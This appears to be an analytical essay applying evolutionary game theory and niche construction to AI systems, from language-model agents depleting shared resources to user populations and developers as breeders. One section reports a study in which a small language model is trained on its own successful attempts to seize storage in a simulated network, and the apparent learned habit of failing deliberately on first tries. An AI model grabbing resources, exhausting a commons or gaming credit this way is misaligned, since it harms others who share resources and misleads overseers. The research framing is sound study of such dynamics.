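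The learner that overfished gains 10 − 4γ, which is positive even if it values the next season as much as this one. The group gains 10 − 20γ, which is negative if γ is above 1/2. A sole owner of the lake would bear the whole loss, so it would have a reason to hold back when γ is above 1/2. With five learners, restraint needs further support, such as a response from the others. If they reacted by joining in and emptying the lake next season, a learner with γ above about 0.68 would lose by overfishing.

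Researchers have studied such problems with learning agents for about a decade. According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Pérolat and colleagues (2017) and Leibo and colleagues (2021) used harvesting games in which agents learned their policies by reinforcement. More recent experiments use language models as the agents. In GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues (2024), groups of these agents share a renewable resource, and most groups fail to preserve it.

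*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compared groups of language models with groups of people in a game where players harvest apples that regrow. Both faced disturbances of increasing severity. Human groups typically finished with apples left, whether or not they could communicate. Language-model groups tended to use up all the apples, and their environments collapsed before 250 steps.

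The researchers then ran a harder version with slower regrowth and 1,000 steps, four times the original length. Human groups remained resilient under almost all conditions, even without communication. The language models had already failed to sustain the easier version, so the researchers left them out of this one, and the direct comparison covers only the shorter games.

The collapses match what the evolutionary models predict when restraint doesn't benefit the individual who practices it, but they are weak evidence that the same process is at work. Language models in such games normally keep the same parameters throughout, so no strategy spreads by selection or learning during play. The agents bring habits from earlier training and may misjudge how quickly a resource regrows. *Draining the Energy Commons* treats overuse of a shared energy supply as a failure of coordination, which is another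 possible explanation.

Giving one agent sole control of the resource would help separate these explanations. If it still used up everything, poor planning would be a likely cause. If it preserved the resource when alone but not in a group, the social dilemma would be a better explanation. Making collapse worse for everyone does not remove that dilemma. In the game in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), all players lose if they completely erode a common stock representing the biosphere, but a player has a selfish reason to hold back only if its own restraint is likely to affect whether the stock survives.

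### When learners change the predicted outcome

Learners can also depart from evolutionary predictions when mutual cooperation is stable. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a stag hunt, in which two players who hunt a stag together get 4 each, a player who hunts hares gets 3, and a player who hunts a stag alone gets 1. Under the replicator equation, stag hunting takes over if more than two-thirds of the players start out hunting stags.

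Garrido-Merchán then calculates what happens when two learners take turns revising their choices and sometimes make mistakes. With moderate noise, both hunt stags 12 per cent of the time and both hunt hares 85 per cent. As mistakes become rarer, the share of time they both hunt hares approaches 100 per cent, whatever their initial choices. Hunting hares is safer if the partner makes a mistake, so persistent exploration can undermine cooperation that would be stable without it.

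Exploration can also stop cycles. For one form of Q-learning, the equation with two actions is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[Δ/τ − ln(x/(1 − x))],

where the temperature τ sets how much the learner explores. The second term pulls x towards one half, much as mutation keeps rare strategies present in a population. In the donation game with c = 1, a learner with τ = 0.5 therefore continues to cooperate about 12 per cent of the time.

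When a large population of identical learners follows this equation in the shared environment of Weitz and colleagues, the closed loops in their main example become inward spirals near the rest point. At the rest point, a third of the actions are still cooperative, as in the original model, but with τ = 0.5 the environment settles at n = 0.63 instead of 0.5. Even a little exploration has this effect on the loops, because nothing else in that example makes them shrink or grow.

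Large learning steps have the opposite effect. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared biological selection, imitation and a learning algorithm called exponential weights in a congestion game. All three follow the replicator equation when their steps are very small. Suppose drivers choose between two roads, each road's payoff is 1 minus its share of the traffic, and 40 per cent of drivers start on the first road. With a step size of 5, the first road's share changes as follows.

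| Rule | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological selection** | 40% | 47% | 49% | 50% | Settles at 50% |
| **Exponential weights** | 40% | 64% | 30% | 76% | Alternates between 14% and 86% |

Selection converges in their model at any step size. Exponential weights become unstable when the step is large enough, and then usually chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can lead to very different paths. The two roads in this example are an exception because they are identical, so the traffic alternates regularly. Imitation can converge, oscillate or become chaotic, depending on the game and the step size. Because the learning rule alone can produce a cycle, a cycle among learners is not in itself evidence of the environmental feedback in the evolutionary models.

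The experiments with language models offer little evidence about cycles, because the resource cannot recover once it collapses. A better test would let the stock regrow from a protected reserve and retrain the agents between seasons. Researchers could then vary the speed of regrowth and the size of the learning steps separately. If cycles persisted with small steps and disappeared when the environment responded faster, this would support the mechanism that Tilman and colleagues describe for environments that regrow or decay.

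## What in an AI system would count as the evolving population?

The replicator equation can describe one learner's actions, many players' strategies or a group of learners in training, so the equation alone does not determine what evolves in an AI system. Biologists have a similar difficulty with niche construction. They agree that beavers' dams change selection on beavers but disagree over whether building a dam is itself an evolutionary process.

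### Process or cause?

The four sceptics among Scott-Phillips and colleagues define evolution as a change in how common DNA sequences are in a population. They recognise four causes of such change: natural selection, random drift, mutation and migration. They compare niche construction to a change in climate, which can alter selection but is not itself a form of evolution. In the dairy example, farming changed the conditions and natural selection spread the ability to digest milk.

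Kevin Laland, an advocate of niche construction theory, counts anything that systematically biases the direction or speed of evolution as an evolutionary process. He points out that information guides dairy farming, so farming changes the environment in a directed way, unlike the weather. Its effects also depend on how much the population farms, often over many generations. No gene for dairy farming had to spread first, so earlier selection cannot fully explain what happened.

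Both sides accept that standard theory could in principle make every prediction niche construction theory makes, so much of the dispute is about which causes should be called processes and whether the newer theory leads researchers to questions they would otherwise miss.

*A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* (Edelaar, Otsuka and Luque, 2022) concludes that both sides are partly right. If genes alone determine how a bird builds its nest, better nests spread by natural selection like any other trait. But suppose birds build warmer nests in response to cold, and their offspring inherit the nests. Nests then change between generations even if every bird has the same number of offspring. Edelaar and colleagues count this second case as a separate evolutionary process, but only for the constructed trait, here the nest.

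They separate the two cases with the Price equation, which divides the change in a trait's average value into two terms:

change in average = Cov(w, z′) + E(z′ − z).

Here z is a parent's trait, z′ is the average trait of its offspring, and w is its number of offspring relative to the population average. The covariance is positive when the parents with the most offspring have offspring with high trait values. The second term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents.

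An example adapted from theirs shows the effect of the second term alone. Suppose one animal in five discovers a new food for itself, and animals whose parents eat it have a 50 per cent chance of learning from them. The share that eats it rises from 20 per cent to 28, then 31, and levels off at a third, even if the food has no effect on how many offspring an animal has.

Retraining a single AI system can produce the same kind of change. In the effort example from performative prediction, each version put in more effort than the last because its predecessor had improved users' responses. If each version counts as the parent of the next, the second term accounts for the whole change, because no version had more successors than another. By Edelaar and colleagues' standard, the constructed trait that evolves is the users' response, and the model's effort changes as a result.

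### A niche without a population

An individual can also alter its niche within its own lifetime, although only populations evolve in response. *How Individualized Niches Arise* (Trappes, Nematipour et al., 2022) distinguishes between changing the environment (construction), selecting a different one (choice) and adjusting to the existing one (conformance). Queens of the California harvester ant, for example, create different social surroundings for themselves by either tolerating or killing other queens when they found a colony.

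By analogy, a recommender that changes its users' tastes constructs a niche, and one that adapts to those tastes through retraining conforms to it. But Trappes and colleagues require the change to affect the individual's fitness, meaning its number of offspring or its contribution to the gene pool of later generations. A recommender has no offspring or genes, so the analogy needs a substitute for fitness, such as how long the system stays in use or how many successors its developer bases on it.

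Trappes and colleagues also require the individual to be actively involved. They exclude changes that human farming makes to an animal's environment, because the animal is only passively involved. A coding agent that rewrites files meets this requirement. If a developer decides to train a successor on a model's output, the model is closer to the farm animal.

Aaby and Ramsey, in *Three Kinds of Niche Construction*, use a broader definition. They define a niche as the relationship between an organism's features and the factors in its environment, so an organism can construct its niche by changing its own features. Almost any training step that changes how a model handles its data could then count as niche construction, and the term would no longer indicate that the system had changed its surroundings.

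### Selection without offspring

Whether an AI system can contain an evolving population also depends on whether selection requires reproduction. The biologist Ford Doolittle proposed that it does not. As *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* describes his idea, individuals that never reproduce or compete can still differ in their chances of survival, so features that help them survive become more common among those that remain.

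Suppose 50 durable units each have a 5 per cent chance of disappearing in any round, and 50 fragile units each have a 20 per cent chance. After ten rounds, about 85 per cent of the remaining units are durable. But only about 35 of the original 100 are left, and none is more durable than the best were at the start.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". One reason for doubt, according to *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, is that without repeated copying and mutation, selection may only sort the variation present at the start, which can then only shrink.

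New variation doesn't have to come from parents, though. In a model in *From episodes to populations*, units form at random. The longest-lasting ones become common, so they take part in more of the interactions that form new units. *From survivors to replicators* (2014) reports simulations in which selection works without reproduction or heredity, and both evolve later, once mutation supplies new variation.

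In *Populations without Reproduction* (2014), Charbonneau argued that reproduction does two separate jobs for a population. It generates new members, and it provides a memory that keeps later members similar to earlier ones. Other processes could do both jobs without any individual having a parent. In the simulation by Papale and colleagues, for example, the environment generates the units, and the marks those units leave behind serve as the memory.

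Language models have both ingredients. Sampling generates new outputs, and the parameters and stored training data preserve a memory of earlier ones, although no output is the offspring of any particular predecessor. By Charbonneau's standard, a model's outputs could therefore be an evolving population. *Defending the importance of lineage-forming reproduction in evolution by natural selection* (2024) replies that none of the real cases Charbonneau and Papale cite demonstrates a standard form of natural selection without parent–offspring lines.

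This disagreement matters more for the patch model than for changes in how common a behaviour is, because in the patch model a newcomer inherits its strategy from its parent and its patch from a stranger. If the same store of data supplies both a system's behaviour and the conditions it faces, those two kinds of inheritance are no longer separate.

### Five candidates

At least five things in AI development could play the part of the population.

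| Candidate | What varies | What gets copied | What they compete for | The patch and who keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actions in a policy** | Choices, such as cooperating or defecting | Nothing, but training makes some more likely | Probability | The state of the environment, which the next action meets, whichever it is |
| **Outputs kept for self-training** | Texts or pieces of code | Records of successful attempts | Influence on the next model | The place where the code runs, which later outputs meet until someone resets it |
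| **Learners in a population** | Parameters and training settings | Whole learners | Places in the population | A learner's own copy of the environment, until the program overwrites or moves the learner |
| **Successive releases** | Versions of a model | Code, data and sometimes parameters | Release, if there are several versions to choose from | Users and public data, which successors share with rivals |
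| **Competing developers** | Methods and products | Methods, through publication and imitation | Money, staff, computing power and users | Mostly shared, though each developer may keep its users' data |

Niche construction requires modification, changed selection and an evolutionary response, and these candidates differ in which of the three tests they pass. Actions can change their surroundings without changing selection. When a single myopic learner enriches its patch, cooperating and defecting gain equally, so selection between them does not change. In the shared environment of Weitz and colleagues, by contrast, cooperation eventually makes defecting the better choice. A policy that trains in that environment passes all three tests, although no action has a patch of its own.

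Learners under population-based training match the patch model most closely. They passed all three tests in the dilemma designed by Krueger and colleagues, because cooperators' changes to their own environments affected which learners the program copied.

A series of releases has the strongest ecological inheritance, because changes to users and the web can outlast many versions. But if each version replaces the last, the population has only one member at a time, so there are no alternatives to select among. A developer can provide alternatives by training several candidates and releasing one. The altered environment then passes the second test only if it changes which candidate the developer prefers.

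*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) instead treats the developers as the organisms. The paper describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, showing that a developer could match a leading American model at a reportedly much lower training cost. By early 2026, several Chinese developers had timed their releases around the Lunar New Year, which Baciak and colleagues interpret as adaptation to DeepSeek's example.

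DeepSeek changed the conditions its rivals faced, and the rivals changed their plans, but the paper does not show that developers who kept to other schedules fell behind. It lists only 15 major laboratories, so chance and individual decisions could easily outweigh any steady selection among them. Methods may be a better population than companies, because a method can spread among many developers without any company failing.

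### Training on whatever gains storage

Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, built a self-training system in which outputs are the population. A small language model works in a simulated network of computers and tries to take over storage space. Each attempt follows the same cycle:

1. The model explores the network, lists strategies for gaining space and writes code to carry one out.
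2. The program runs the code and measures the change in available space. If the code fails, the model gets up to three chances to correct it.
3. The program keeps the records of attempts that gained space.
4. After about 4,500 records, the researchers train a new version on them and start again.

The experiment had three lineages of 13 versions each, named Terese, Miri and Katalin. At first, all three trained on everything their earlier versions had collected. Terese continued to do so throughout. From the sixth version, Miri used only the three most recent sets of records, and Katalin used only the three sets from its best-performing versions. The table gives the average share of total space that each version freed in separate tests.

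| Lineage | Version 1 | Version 5 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Terese: all records** | 3.1% | 12.8% | 16.6% |
| **Miri: most recent records** | 3.4% | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| **Katalin: best-performing records** | 4.3% | 8.9% | 5.7% |

Katalin peaked at 11.6 per cent and then collapsed. Dodgson and colleagues attribute the collapse to a mixture of strategies that had each worked well but did not fit together. However, each method had only one lineage, and by version 5 Terese was already freeing twice as much space as Miri under the same method. Chance differences between lineages may therefore explain part of the later gap.

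Storage did not determine whether a lineage continued, although the title suggests that the models themselves had to survive. Miri's second version freed less space than its first and still had a successor. The program selected among the records by checking whether each attempt had gained space. The model's instructions also gave its goal as finding and freeing up space.

Treating the records as the population suggests another explanation for the paper's most striking result. In later training runs of Terese and Katalin, each model's first attempt at code always failed, even though a larger share of all its code ran than at the start. Dodgson and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to fail deliberately, because error messages gave them useful information.

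Failures may also have spread because attempts that included them produced more records. A successful attempt with no errors produces three records, and each correction adds another. Every record from a successful attempt receives equal credit, including the code that failed. If half of the successful attempts had no errors and half had one, the attempts with an error would supply 57 per cent of the next training set. Failing first could then become more common without helping the model gain space. Giving every successful attempt the same total weight would help separate the two explanations.

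The records pass from one version to the next, but the program replaces the altered network with a new one once the model has taken all the space it can or damaged the network too badly to continue. Until then, earlier attempts can change which strategies work, and Dodgson and colleagues note that a strategy may stop working as the network changes. The system therefore passes the test of modification and plausibly the test of changed selection.

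It is less clear whether strategies evolved in response to the agent's own changes, since learning how such networks normally work would also improve performance. Researchers could test this by comparing lineages that get a fresh network after every attempt with lineages that keep the altered one. If the two groups developed different strategies, the changes to the network would be a likely cause.

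### Are coding agents niche constructors?

Baciak and colleagues explicitly call the AI agents of early 2026 niche constructors. Their main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which changes the programs it will later work on. They also mention software agents that give robots new skills, and agents that made 110 improvements in 12 hours to a program for training small language models. They interpret these examples as AI systems becoming more integrated with their surroundings, but not yet redesigning themselves.

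Coding agents clearly pass the first test, because their job is to change files. On the second test, Baciak and colleagues describe how changed programs create new opportunities for the agent, but they report no measurements of whether these changes affect which agents or behaviours succeed. The training improvements come closer to shaping descendants, but the program reproduces GPT-2, a 2019 model, rather than a successor to the agents that improved it.

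Their account also leaves open what the population is, because it treats agents as the organisms in one passage and companies as the organisms in another. A company that makes an agent could benefit if its customers' programs gradually came to suit that agent, and the agent's habits could spread if the company trained on successful sessions. Evidence that one of these populations is evolving would not show that the other is.

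A transplant experiment could test the link to selection. Biologists measure local adaptation partly by testing whether individuals do better in their own location than elsewhere. Similarly, two agents could maintain separate copies of the same program for several months, then each work on both copies. If each did better on the copy it had maintained, it would have altered its surroundings in its own favour. For a population to evolve, customers would also have to keep the better-performing agent, or developers would have to train on its successes.

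If both agents did better on the same copy, its maintainer would have produced a shared benefit. A customer could then switch to a rival agent and keep that benefit, much as a defector in the patch model can take over a patch that a cooperator made rich.

### When the users evolve

*Evolutionary Prediction Games*, by Eden Saig and Nir Rosenfeld, treats groups of users as the population and the model as their environment. A group's fitness is the accuracy of the predictions it receives, because the paper assumes that satisfied users stay and invite others while dissatisfied users leave.

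Suppose a model that never changes is right 90 per cent of the time for group A and 80 per cent for group B. If A starts with 10 per cent of the users, then under the replicator equation A's share reaches half after 22 units of time and 90 per cent after 44. Eventually almost all users belong to A. Average accuracy rises from 81 towards 90 per cent because the remaining users are easier to predict, although the model has not improved.

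Retraining can change which group takes over. Suppose the developer can choose between two models, one with 90 per cent accuracy for A and 60 per cent for B, and the other with the reverse. The model that suits the larger group is more accurate overall. Choosing it makes that group grow, which strengthens the case for choosing it again. Overall accuracy is 75 per cent at an even split and approaches 90 per cent as one group takes over.

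Saig and Rosenfeld prove a general version of this result for a developer that always deploys the most accurate model available. Each model's overall accuracy is a linear function of the mix of users. The best available accuracy is the highest of these lines at each point, so its graph curves upwards and peaks where only one group remains. Several groups can coexist in principle, but any small change in the mix pushes it further from that balance.

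Coexistence can become stable when training is imperfect. In one experiment on recognising handwritten digits, group A had mostly even digits and group B mostly odd ones. The researchers mislabelled a fifth of the examples of each group's common digits, and the network memorised many of these errors. Group B's few even digits had correct labels, so B's data helped the network with the digits that A needed most, and A's data did the same for B. A group therefore gained an advantage when it became rare. The two groups settled into a stable mixture with 80.4 per cent accuracy, close to the 84 per cent that the faulty labels allowed.

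In another experiment, one group had ordinary photographs and the other had mirror images of them. Training on both gave 93.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.6 per cent for either alone, but the mixture was unstable. Saig and Rosenfeld stabilised it by training as if the mix had moved the opposite way. If the target is an even split and one group has grown to 60 per cent, the developer weights the data as if that group made up only 40 per cent. The model then favours the other group until the balance returns.

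The images were real, but the researchers simulated how the groups grew or shrank as users invited others or left. The theory also assumes separate groups with no outside influences on their size. Even so, the theory gives a reason to be careful when a system appears fair. Any groups that coexist at equilibrium receive equally accurate predictions, but others may already have left because the system served them badly.

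When the model is retrained, the users pass all three tests of niche construction: their data change the model, the changed model alters which groups do well, and the mix of users shifts in response. When the model is fixed, they fail the first test because their data don't change it. All groups use the same model, so no group has an environment of its own. A group therefore benefits from its own contribution only to the extent that the model comes to suit it better than it suits the other groups.

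### The developer as breeder

Developers choose the training data, set the goals and decide which models to release, so they may resemble breeders more than a natural environment. Darwin used breeding to explain natural selection. Breeders choose which dogs or pigeons reproduce, and nature in effect selects among animals in a similar way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains. If models are like bred pigeons, developers' aims may explain the models' traits without niche construction.

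This explanation works well when a developer judges models on fixed tests and trains them on data that earlier models did not affect, but less well when the developer relies on users' ratings, recent web pages or records of an agent's work, which earlier models helped to shape. The developer still chooses which models to keep, but which ones do best depends partly on what earlier models did, much as one herd's grazing changes the pasture on which a farmer judges the next.

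The effort example shows how this could reverse a choice. Suppose a developer compares two candidates, one with an effort of 1 and the other with an effort of 1.5. If users' average response is 1, as it is before any system has made an effort, the first candidate scores 0.5 and the second 0.375. If an earlier system has raised the response to 1.5, they score 1 and 1.125. The developer applies the same standard in both cases but prefers the second candidate in the latter case.

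A developer could run this comparison on real systems by ranking the same candidates twice, once for users who had the earlier model and once for similar users who had not. If a different candidate won, that would show that the earlier model had changed selection. If the rankings matched, the developer's goals would be enough to explain the choice, even if the earlier model had changed its users in other ways.
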